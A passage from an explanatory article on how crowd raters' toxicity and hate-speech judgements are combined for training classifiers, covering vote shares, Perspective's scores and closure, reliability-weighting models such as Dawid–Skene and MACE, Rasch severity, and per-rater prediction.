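As expected, training on vote shares helps a classifier to predict vote shares. More surprisingly, the AUC columns show that classifiers trained on vote shares also predicted the majority better than classifiers trained on majority labels. The gains are small, and the gain of 0.06 could easily be chance, especially as the researchers used the same held-out comments to tune and compare the classifiers. But the classifier trained on vote shares did better in all four pairs.

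Wulczyn and colleagues didn't test why this happens, but the way the classifiers learn suggests an explanation. Training adjusts the program to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a yes-or-no question it is

loss = −[y log(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

where y is the stored label and s is the classifier's score. Take a comment that six of ten raters called an attack. Its majority label is y = 1, so the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, and training pushes the classifier towards certainty just as it would for a comment that all ten raters flagged. If the stored label is the vote share, y = 0.6, and the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.6.

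Majority labels for close cases also depend heavily on which raters happen to be chosen. If 60 per cent of the whole pool would call a comment an attack, a random panel of ten will fail to produce a majority for "attack" 37 per cent of the time. One rater's answer can change the majority label from 0 to 1 but moves the vote share by only 0.1. A classifier trained on vote shares therefore has less random error to fit and learns which comments are close cases.

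The two kinds of training also give scores different meanings. A classifier trained on vote shares estimates the fraction of raters who would consider a comment an attack, while one trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most of a panel would. If 70 per cent of the pool would flag a comment, the ideal score is 0.70 for the first classifier and, with panels of ten, about 0.85 for the second. Anyone who reads the second score as a vote share will overestimate how many people object to the comment.

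### Measuring a classifier in raters

Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to know how many crowdworkers their classifier could replace. They collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 comments and randomly set aside ten ratings per comment. They then averaged between one and ten of the remaining ratings and measured how well this average predicted the ten set aside. They repeated this 25 times with new random splits and tested their best logistic regression classifier the same way.

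| Predictor | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| 3 raters | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| 5 raters | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| 10 raters | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Classifier | 97.19 | 66.02 |

The classifier did better than three raters on both AUC and Spearman correlation. It roughly matched five raters on AUC but did worse than five on Spearman correlation, so the researchers describe it as being as good as three crowdworkers.

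The figures for human raters rise quickly and then flatten, much as Condorcet's theorem predicts. But the answer treated as correct was the opinion of ten more people from the same pool of 4,053 crowdworkers. The rise shows that a larger panel represents its pool better, and it would have occurred even if the whole pool shared a mistaken idea of what a personal attack is. The researchers acknowledge that they knew little about the workers, who might interpret the term differently from Wikipedia's own community.

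A classifier with a high AUC can still give many wrong verdicts, because attacks are so rare. Wulczyn and colleagues flagged comments that scored above 0.425, the threshold at which false alarms and missed attacks were equal in number. This gave a good estimate of how common attacks were. But only 63 per cent of the flagged comments were attacks according to the majority label, and the classifier found 63 per cent of the attacks. That error rate may be acceptable for a study of Wikipedia as a whole, but it would be a poor basis for punishing individual writers.

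### Civil Comments and the threshold

Jigsaw applied the vote share on a much larger scale. The commenting platform Civil Comments closed at the end of 2017 and released about two million of its users' comments. Jigsaw paid for human ratings of them. Each comment's toxicity label is the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, according to *Civil Comments*, Papers With Code 2's page on the dataset. The version that Borkan and colleagues describe has 1,804,875 comments, of which 8 per cent are toxic.

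Accounts differ on the number of raters per comment. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, which describes a hosted copy of the dataset, gives ten. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports between three and ten, with up to thousands for some comments. If VentureBeat is right, the same share can be based on very different amounts of evidence. With three raters, a share of 0.67 means that two said yes, and if one of them had said no, it would have been 0.33. With a thousand raters, one different answer would change the share by only 0.001.

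The copy on Hugging Face marks a comment as toxic if the share of raters who called it toxic is at least 0.5. This turns the vote share back into a majority vote, except that a tie now counts as toxic, so the label no longer distinguishes an even split from a unanimous toxic vote.

A developer can choose another threshold, which changes how many raters have to agree before a comment is flagged. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.5 flags the threat and the banter, 0.8 flags only the threat, and 0.4 flags everything except the bland remark. R4 and R5 would want to flag the coded insult but not the banter. No threshold does this, because they are outnumbered and the insult has a lower share than the banter.

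### What a Perspective score meant

A program trained on vote shares should predict vote shares, and people often understood the scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity service, in this way. VentureBeat explained that if seven out of ten people rate a comment as toxic, a system might predict a 70 per cent likelihood that someone will find it toxic. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub quoted a description of Perspective's score as a probability indicating "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as having an attribute such as toxicity.

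Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading, arguing that Perspective's scores do not correspond to agreement among raters, the severity of a comment or the prevalence of toxicity. They report that Jigsaw's technical documentation describes scores normalised against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike in ordinary comment sections.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when half of all comments are toxic, a score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that a comment is toxic, so the score multiplies the odds of toxicity by four. If only 8 per cent of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the same score means a chance of about 26 per cent. At the 0.9 per cent rate of attacks in Wikipedia's random sample, it means 3.5 per cent. Perspective's real scores may not have followed this calculation exactly, but a user could not safely assume that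 a score of 0.8 meant eight out of ten readers would find the comment toxic.

Many users still needed a cut-off. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents an add-on for comment sections that rejects comments scoring above a threshold, 0.8 by default. Conversation AI, the initiative behind Perspective's models, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors, and suggested using the scores to help human moderators choose what to review.

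A single threshold can also treat groups differently. In 2019, Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on simple artificial sentences. The first version ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones containing the word "homosexual" only 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Any threshold that caught most of the toxic sentences would have flagged many of these harmless ones. Jigsaw added training data to correct this bias, and the later version ranked the sentences correctly 91 per cent of the time. Results on real comments improved less, and Hartmann and colleagues still list excessive flagging of LGBTQIA+ content among Perspective's documented failures.

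### The closure of Perspective

Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, to find out what problems relying on it had caused researchers. Fifty of the papers used it to measure online discussion. The team's main complaint about reliability is that Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number to cite. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded language change, but it made old and new scores hard to compare.

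*RealToxicityPrompts* is a collection of text openings for checking whether language models produce toxic continuations. When researchers scored it again with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

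Some researchers also used Perspective to label training data and to evaluate the resulting systems, so a system could score well by reproducing Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues admit that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors could be worse.

Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a tool devoted to this one task. It will not directly help users move to another service. After the closure, nobody outside the company will be able to rescore a text to check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to publish its models and rating guidelines.

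Switching to another classifier would not necessarily remove the old choices about what counts as toxic. Detoxify, which they call the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They require a successor to give a score that reflects how far people agree. A well-calibrated vote share would do this, though it would still depend on who gave the ratings.

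### Posts that divide raters

Disputed posts remain hard to classify even when a model is trained on vote shares. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and disagreed about nearly half of the posts. The researchers trained the same language model once on majority labels and once on vote shares.

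| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% |

Both versions lost about 22 points on disputed posts. A third version predicted each rater's answer separately, as Davani and colleagues had, and did slightly worse, at 54.5 per cent. Training on vote shares made the model a little less confident in its wrong answers on posts that divided raters between "hate speech" and "offensive". Its average confidence in those answers was 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the version trained on majority labels.

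The drop looks less dramatic given how the researchers measured it. They counted the majority label as correct even on disputed posts, so a model that agreed with the dissenting rater was marked wrong. One of the three raters, picked at random, would match a two-to-one majority only 67 per cent of the time. Vote shares from three raters are also crude. A two-to-one split is stored as 0.67 whether the wider pool of raters is nearly unanimous or evenly divided, which may be why vote shares helped less here than with Wikipedia's ten raters.

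Muhumuza and colleagues argue that raters set different thresholds for hate. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their labels, and in 58 per cent of pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", their selections overlapped by more than half. These raters apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently. However, the posts were short and often contained obvious slurs, so some overlap was likely anyway. The researchers also concede that three raters are too few to distinguish different standards from mistakes.

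In a study of Arabic comments, training on vote shares brought predictions closer to the raters' answers on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The overall score stayed about the same. For the study, *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. The resulting models' scores did not reliably identify disputed comments, so a moderator could not use them to find the cases that need a second opinion.

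Bazaid and Zubiaga also show that models with similar overall scores against majority labels can make different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, scored fairly close to the smaller models they had trained on the ratings. But it wrongly flagged material such as religious advice on modesty, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A platform that switched from one to the other would make a similar number of errors, but they would affect different people.

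### Other simple rules

A developer who worries about missing harm can store the most severe label that any rater gave, while one who worries about false accusations can store the mildest. In the invented table, the severe rule flags A, B and C, and the mild rule flags only A. The severe rule is very sensitive to rater mistakes. If five raters each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless comments, independently of one another, the rule will flag 41 per cent of harmless comments.

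Dehghan and colleagues compared these rules with averages, and with versions that took raters' confidence into account, on 11,021 Turkish tweets about subjects such as refugees and relations with Greece. They concluded that developers should keep disputed tweets, because these are the harder examples and can improve a classifier if the developer combines their labels carefully. However, they tested the classifiers only on tweets with a unanimous or clear majority label, which leaves out the tweets where the choice of rule matters most.

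In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) applied a minority rule, which keeps the label that the fewest raters chose, to two English datasets about sexism. One dataset sorts sexist posts into eleven types. Five types that are harder to recognise, including threats, backhanded compliments and condescending advice, made up 26 per cent of its labels under the minority rule, compared with 11 per cent under majority vote and 12 per cent when an expert decided.

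Some of these differences arise because a post can fit two types. After seeing a woman drive into a garage door, one writer joked that women are good at stunt work. The majority called this a descriptive attack and the minority called it a backhanded compliment, and both labels seem right. Training on majority labels can then make the rarer types almost disappear from a model's predictions. Condescending advice accounted for 3.3 per cent of the majority labels in the test data, but one such model predicted it for only 0.15 per cent of posts.

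The other dataset had five raters per post and a yes-or-no label. Switching from the majority to the minority rule raised the proportion of sexist posts in the test data only from 31.5 to 34.3 per cent. But it raised the proportion that one trained model classified as sexist from 31.5 to 43.4 per cent, and for another model from 28.3 to 48.6 per cent. Pandya and colleagues conclude that models can amplify a bias in the labels. A simpler explanation may be that the two sets of training labels differed more than the overall proportion of sexist posts suggests. The raters were unanimous on only 66 per cent of posts, so the minority rule reversed the label on the remaining third, but reversals in opposite directions mostly cancelled out in the total.

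Pandya and colleagues also had an expert review 100 disputed posts from this second dataset. The expert considered 69 per cent of the disagreements valid differences of opinion. The rest were probably mistakes, which a minority rule could store as labels. Pandya and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the task. A streaming channel that tolerates no sexism might act on a minority's objection, while a large platform might want to be more certain that most users would agree.

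In the invented table, if unanimous labels stay as they are, the minority rule labels the threat and the coded insult toxic and the banter not toxic, just as R4 and R5 did. But it matches them only because they are outnumbered. If two more members of their group joined the pool and answered as they did, the same rule would give the answers of R1, R2 and R3.

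## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Majority votes and vote shares count every rater equally, including one who clicks at random. Developers usually don't know which raters are reliable or which labels are right, and they would need one to work out the other. Some statistical models therefore estimate the labels and the raters' error rates together, assuming that each comment has a hidden true label that raters report with some error.

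*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed the classic model for weighting raters by estimated reliability. It was designed for medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. The model assumes that every item has one correct label, which suits facts about a patient because they don't depend on who records them, but raters of toxicity may disagree because they hold different standards.

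### The Dawid–Skene model

For a yes-or-no question, the model describes each rater j by two probabilities. Sensitivity, s_j, is the probability that the rater answers "toxic" when the comment is truly toxic. Specificity, t_j, is the probability that the rater answers "not toxic" when it isn't. A rater who answers by tossing a coin has 0.5 on both, while one who flags nearly everything has a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0.

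Let π be the proportion of comments that are truly toxic. For each comment i, the model calculates how probable the raters' answers would be in either case:

a_i = the product, over all raters, of s_j for each "toxic" answer and 1 − s_j for each "not toxic" answer

b_i = the product, over all raters, of 1 − t_j for each "toxic" answer and t_j for each "not toxic" answer

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product, over all comments, of

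π a_i + (1 − π) b_i

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes that they make mistakes independently, as Condorcet's theorem does.

The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm looks for the values of π, s_j and t_j that make this likelihood as large as possible. It needs a starting estimate of q_i, the probability that comment i is toxic, and the vote share will do. It then alternates between two steps:

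1. **Update the raters (M-step).** Set π to the average of the q_i. Set s_j to the sum of q_i over the comments that rater j called toxic, divided by the sum of q_i over all comments. Set t_j to the sum of 1 − q_i over the comments that rater j called not toxic, divided by the sum of 1 − q_i over all comments.
2. **Update the labels (E-step).** Set q_i = π a_i / [π a_i + (1 − π) b_i].

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". But the result can depend on the starting point. For instance, swapping the two labels throughout and assuming that raters are usually wrong gives the same likelihood. Starting from the vote shares steers the algorithm away from this solution.

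Weighting raters by estimated reliability can improve on a majority vote when raters differ in quality. Suppose two raters call a comment toxic and a third disagrees. The first two are each right 70% of the time, on toxic and non-toxic comments alike, and the third is right 95% of the time on both. If half of all comments are toxic and the raters err independently, the probability that this comment is toxic is only 22%, although a majority vote would label it toxic.

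### Running it on the invented table

The vote shares for comments A to D are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so π starts at 0.5. R1, R2 and R3 called A and B toxic, which gives each of them a sensitivity of (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. R4 and R5 called A and C toxic, which gives each of them (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. Each rater's specificity equals their sensitivity.

For B, the in-group banter, the E-step compares two products:

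toxic: 0.5 × 0.8³ × 0.3² = 0.02304

not toxic: 0.5 × 0.2³ × 0.7² = 0.00196

The new probability is 0.02304 / (0.02304 + 0.00196) = 0.92. The same calculation lowers the probability for C, the coded insult, to 0.08. A second round removes almost all of the remaining doubt.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 (both measures) | – | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| R4, R5 (both measures) | – | 0.70 | 0.54 |
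| Probability that B is toxic | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.9999 |
| Probability that C is toxic | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.0001 |

In the third round, the estimated reliability of R4 and R5 drops to 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and their answers have almost no effect after that. Because the algorithm counts their consistent dissent as unreliability, it assigns near certainty to the majority's label even though the raters split three to two.

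The same answers also fit the opposite explanation, in which R4 and R5 are always right and the other three toss coins. If the algorithm started from that explanation, it would stay there. This explanation has a lower likelihood only because it needs three coin-tossers instead of two, and the third one's four answers have a probability of 1/16. If two more raters from R4 and R5's group gave the same answers as they did, the probability that B is toxic would fall from 0.43 to 0.08 in one round, and the algorithm would end up classifying R1, R2 and R3 as the coin-tossers.

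Most comments in a real dataset are easy, so a developer who looked only at the reliability scores would miss the effect. With 45 comments like A, 45 like D, five like B and five like C, R4 and R5 would score a respectable 0.9 on both measures, but the algorithm would overrule them on all ten disputed comments.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates how easy each item is. A rater with ability α labels an item of ease β correctly with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). GLAD could therefore attribute some of the disagreement about B and C to hard comments instead of poor raters. But it assigns each comment one ease value for all raters, whereas a coded insult is easier to label for people with the right background knowledge.

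### Raters who guess

Some raters on crowdwork platforms maximise their pay by answering quickly without reading. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models this behaviour. For each item, a rater either reports the true label, with a probability called trustworthiness, or guesses. A guess depends on the rater's habits, such as always picking the first option, and not on the item, though it may be right by luck. The model assumes that raters who try are always right, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

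This assumption leaves MACE with fewer probabilities to estimate, which helps when each rater has judged few items. With four possible answers, MACE estimates four probabilities for each rater and Dawid–Skene estimates 12. For a yes-or-no question, trustworthiness equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The final Dawid–Skene values for the invented table therefore give R1, R2 and R3 a trustworthiness of 1, and R4 and R5 a trustworthiness of 0, meaning that they guess every time.

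Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks with correct answers supplied by experts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best version's estimates of raters' trustworthiness correlated with their true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on every task, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average agreement with the others. The labels themselves improved less. MACE got 93 per cent right on the sentence task, compared with 90 per cent for majority vote, and 94 instead of 93 per cent on a task about the order of events. Both scored 99 per cent on the third task. In simulations where many of the 20 raters guessed, MACE needed fewer good raters than majority vote to recover the right answers.

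None of these tasks was about toxicity, and the results don't show how MACE treats raters who sincerely disagree with the majority. The psychiatrist who gave almost every response a 2 for "boundaries" would look much like a rater who guesses, despite following a definite rule.

### Strict raters and careless raters

A rater who calls more comments hateful than others do may be careless or may consistently apply a stricter standard. The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, used a model that treats strictness as a stable characteristic of the rater instead of an error. The model, presented in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), comes from educational testing, where examiners may give the same essay different marks.

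Raters answered ten questions about each comment, including how respectful it was, whether it dehumanised a group, whether it called for violence and whether it was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers, which the researchers ordered from least to most hateful. The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose answer k instead of the answer just below it:

log [P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

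Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for genocide. τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k, and α is the rater's "severity". A severe rater gives low scores, as a severe examiner does, but here a low score means the comment is less hateful. Raters with a high α therefore tend to rate comments as less hateful, and the raters whom most people would call strict have a low α.

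A rater with a higher α is slower to see hate. On a yes-or-no question for which θ, δ and τ cancel out, a rater with α = 0 answers yes half the time, one with α = −1 does so 73 per cent of the time, and one with α = 1 does so 27 per cent of the time. If two comments each get two yes answers out of four, the one whose raters have higher α values receives the higher score. Two raters can give different answers without either being wrong, so Kennedy and colleagues judge raters by whether they apply their own standard consistently, not by how often they agree with others.

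The project collected 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and each rater judged 26 of them. To estimate severity, the researchers had to compare raters who had judged different comments. They assigned the comments so that chains of shared comments connected all the raters, and gave every rater six comments from a small reference set. Each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings, while each ordinary comment received four.

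The scores had a reliability of 0.94, which means that nearly all the variation between comments' scores was real rather than estimation error. This figure may be too high, because the model treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as separate evidence even though some questions overlap heavily. For example, the answers about insult and respect correlated at 0.89. The estimates of raters' severity also had a reliability of 0.94, so raters differed consistently in strictness.

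Raters' agreement on the single hate speech question explained only 36 per cent of the variation in the comments' scores, partly because a yes or no doesn't record how hateful a comment is. The researchers also trained a language model to predict the scores from the text. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.84, compared with 0.66 for Perspective's toxicity score. That comparison favours the new model, because Jigsaw hadn't trained Perspective to predict these scores.

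In the invented table, all five raters called two comments toxic, so the Rasch model would give them the same severity and count their answers equally, rather than treating R4 and R5 as if they answered at random. B would still score higher than C, because three raters flagged B and only two flagged C. Severity shifts a rater's answers in the same direction on every comment, so it cannot describe a rater who is more lenient than others about reclaimed slurs and stricter about coded insults.

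Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that a rater's severity varies with the subject of the comment. They used the same dataset and estimated each rater's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. Other things being equal, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer when the comment was about Black people were 1.42 times as high for the typical Black rater and 0.97 times as high for the typical white rater. Political ideology also predicted the difference. Most individual raters showed no statistically significant difference, but each had judged only a few comments about either group.

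Kennedy and colleagues described severity as a bias to remove. The later team, which included two of them, rejected the word "bias" because it implies a true label that may not exist. The difference matters because adjusting for severity puts every comment on the standard of the average rater in the pool. This makes scores fairer to compare, but if members of a targeted group are stricter for good reason and make up a small part of the pool, it also moves the scores away from that group's standard.

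### Judging raters by their own consistency

Most of these methods estimate a rater's reliability by comparing their answers with other people's. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) instead check whether each rater's answers are consistent with each other. They show a language model ten of a rater's answers as examples and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they conclude that the rater is inconsistent and remove all of that rater's answers. In principle, this method keeps the answers of a rater who disagrees with everybody else but sticks to a recognisable standard.

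The researchers tested the method on two datasets of offensive comments rated by Democrats, Republicans and Independents. After removing the inconsistent raters, they combined the remaining answers within each political group and had a language model predict the group's label for new comments. They compared the results with those of CrowdTruth, which scores raters by their agreement with others. The figures are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and drop with both false alarms and missed cases.

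| Group | Toxicity Ratings: CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings: ARTICLE | VOICED: CrowdTruth | VOICED: ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE scored higher in every case, but the test favours it. The same language model, Mistral-7B, identified the raters who were hard to predict and then predicted the labels of the rest. Removing raters whom a model predicts badly should make its later predictions look better, whether or not those raters were careless. The method also discarded about 30 per cent of the raters in Toxicity Ratings and 45 per cent in VOICED.

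One of the researchers' own examples shows how a reasonable rater could be judged unreliable. The rater had, supposedly inconsistently, marked a remark about former students' passion for the arts as offensive but passed a comment about a basketball player that contained a racial slur. The first rating is hard to defend. But the basketball comment reads like friendly slang, much like B in the invented table, so "not offensive" is a defensible answer. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, may not distinguish friendly from hostile uses of a slur, so a rater who does so reliably could look erratic. Conversely, a rater who marks everything offensive without reading could look reliable, because their answers are very easy to predict.

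When Dutta and colleagues repeated the exercise with other language models, the sets of inconsistent raters overlapped by 60 to 68 per cent, counting the raters in both sets as a share of those in either. The overlap with CrowdTruth's low-scoring raters was only 16 to 40 per cent, so agreeing with others and being self-consistent are different properties. The researchers acknowledge that ARTICLE still can't reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

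### Raters who make the same mistakes

Dawid–Skene counts the answers of R1, R2 and R3 in full even if the three tend to make the same mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose that R1 to R3 always give the same answer, and so do R4 and R5. Each group should then count as one vote. With the reliabilities from round 1, the probability that B is toxic would be 0.63 instead of 0.92.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) estimates the links between raters from their answers. It uses an Ising model, which comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. In the paper's version, each pair of raters has a coupling. A positive coupling makes both raters more likely to answer "toxic" together than their individual tendencies would suggest, and a negative one makes this less likely.

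If the couplings are the same for toxic and non-toxic comments, the best rule is still a weighted vote, though estimating the weights has to take the couplings into account. If they differ, agreement between particular raters is itself evidence, and the rule becomes

log-odds of toxic = b + Σ a_j x_j + Σ b_jk x_j x_k

where x_j is 1 if rater j answered "toxic" and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, a_j is the weight of rater j's answer, and b_jk is an extra weight that counts when j and k both answer "toxic". The researchers prove that ignoring the couplings can be costly. In some cases every rater is better than chance, yet a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of comments wrong however many raters join, because sometimes most of them err together.

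Their toxicity test used 4,000 comments from Jigsaw's data, drawn equally from four ranges of vote share. The raters were six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The correct answer was the label that at least half of the human raters had given.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.69 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.72 |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 0.77 |
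| Ising model, different couplings | 0.79 |

The improvement is substantial, but it shows only that the method is better at recovering the human majority's judgement from the answers of six language models, not that the majority was right. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test the method on human crowds, which would be much harder. Six raters form only 15 pairs, and every pair can judge every comment. The 7,619 raters that Kennedy and colleagues kept form about 29 million pairs, most of which never judged the same comment.

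### Careless raters and outnumbered ones

The main objection to reliability weighting is that it silences minorities. Dutta and colleagues give the example of raters from two warring countries who are asked which side is winning. If most raters come from one country, those from the other will look like outliers, and a method that discounts outliers will remove their view. The invented table shows the same effect. The formula contains no prejudice, but R4 and R5 lose their influence purely because there are only two of them.

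But the Berkeley data contain good evidence that some raters are careless. After rating a comment's overall sentiment, raters had to say whether it was about a group defined by characteristics such as race or religion. Each rater's 26 comments included at least six that were, but a distinct cluster of raters identified only about one. They had a reason to answer "no", because it let them skip most of the remaining questions. Whether a comment mentions a group is largely a matter of fact, so a different view of hate speech can hardly explain their answers. Weighting all raters equally gives such careless answers as much influence as R4's considered judgement.

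Kennedy and colleagues used several criteria to remove 31.6 per cent of their raters. Some of these, such as whether a rater found too few comments about groups, probably caught careless raters. They also excluded raters with extreme severity, even though the model is meant to adjust for severity. This may have removed people with sincere but unusual standards.

Another criterion was infit, which measures how far a rater's answers depart from the model's predictions. The expected value is 1, and higher values mean more unexpected answers. On the disputed comments B and C, R1 to R3 would score 0.67, R4 and R5 would score 1.5, and a rater who tossed a coin would average about 1.1. R4 and R5 would fall below the project's upper limit of 1.9, but on these two comments they look more erratic than a rater who answers at random.

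Better evidence would come from data that few projects collect systematically:

- **Obvious comments.** R4 and R5 agreed with everyone about the threat and the bland remark. A coin-tosser would get about half of such comments wrong.
- **Repeated comments.** If raters judge ten comments again some weeks later, a coin-tosser has only a one in 1,024 chance of giving the same ten answers. Someone with a settled standard should repeat most of them. Raters who always give the same answer would pass, but the obvious comments would expose them.
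- **Shared comments.** Two coin-tossers agree on about 50 of 100 comments. If R4 and R5 agreed with each other on 95 while differing from the rest, guessing could not explain it. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend a similar check for leftover correlations before anyone assumes that raters are independent.
- **Reasons.** A short explanation for a sample of answers can reveal whether a dissenter misread the comment or recognised a reclaimed slur.

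These checks can identify raters whose judgements should be excluded, but they don't establish whose standard to use among the rest. If the raters were applying a written rule against certain slurs, R4 and R5 misapplied it to B, and it would be reasonable to give them less weight on such comments. If they were asked whether they personally found the banter toxic, R4 and R5 answered correctly, but a method that estimates one true label will still overrule them.

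## Predicting each rater's answer before combining

Majority vote, vote shares and reliability weights all combine raters' answers before a classifier learns from them. A developer who later prefers another rule has to retrain the classifier, which is possible only if the individual answers were kept. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) instead trained classifiers to predict each rater's answer for a new text, then combined the predictions. They reasoned that a rater with a settled standard answers consistently, whereas majority labels can contradict one another when different raters judge different texts.

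### Three designs

All the programs they compared use BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In the baseline, an ordinary classifier, this is the probability of the majority label. The researchers tried three ways of predicting individual raters instead:

- An ensemble has a separate copy of BERT for each rater, with its own final layer, and trains it only on that rater's answers.
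- A multi-label model has one copy of BERT for everybody and one final layer with an output for each rater.
- A multi-task model also has one copy of BERT for everybody, but gives each rater a separate final layer, called a classification head.

In an ensemble, R4's program would learn only from comments that R4 had judged. In the other two designs, every rater's answers are used to adjust the shared copy of BERT, so training on R1's answers may help the program detect features of a comment that also matter to R4.

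Either the multi-label or the multi-task model could make any prediction that the other could, so a gap between their results must come from how training went. Each output of the multi-label model has its own 768 weights. A multi-task head has two sets of weights, one for "hate" and one for "not hate", but only the difference between their totals affects the probability, so the two sets work as one.

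### Missing answers

Most raters judge only some of the comments, so the training loss has to skip the gaps:

loss = Σ_i Σ_j −[y_ij log(p_ij) + (1 − y_ij) log(1 − p_ij)]

Here y_ij is rater j's answer to comment i, p_ij is the predicted probability that this answer is 1, and the inner sum covers only the raters who judged comment i. This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, but with one term per answer instead of one per comment. Raters who judged more comments therefore have more influence on the shared copy of BERT.

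Suppose R2 and R3 had never judged B, the banter with a reclaimed slur. B would then contribute three terms to the loss, one each for R1, R4 and R5. Training on B would not change R2's and R3's heads, but it would still adjust the copy of BERT they depend on.

For each new comment, every head predicts its rater's answer, and the majority of the predictions becomes the label. In this example, the stored majority label for B would be "not toxic", because R4 and R5 outvote R1. But if the program had learned from other comments that R2 and R3 usually agree with R1, it would predict a three-to-two vote for "toxic". The program predicts every rater's answer for every comment, so two similar comments should no longer get opposite labels just because different raters judged them.

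R4 and R5 are still outvoted, however. If the predictions are accurate and every rater counts equally, the verdicts match a majority vote by the whole pool. But the developer now has all five predicted answers and can apply a different rule to them without retraining anything.

### The test on Gab posts

The researchers first tested the designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters gave 86,529 answers on whether posts contained hate speech, and at least three of them rated each post. About 9 per cent of the posts are hateful by majority label, according to the counts in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

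In the table below, precision is the percentage of flagged posts that were hateful by majority label, and recall is the percentage of hateful posts that the model flagged. F1 combines the two. The last column gives the time needed to train on 80 per cent of the posts.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, majority label | F1, individual answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | – | 20.5 |
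| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 60.94 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 | 60.65 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 63.20 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than a baseline classifier trained on majority labels, and took less than two minutes longer to train. Its F1 also varied less when the researchers repeated the test, with a standard deviation of 0.2 compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The ensemble took almost eight times as long as the baseline to train and did worst, presumably because some raters had given too few answers to train a whole model.

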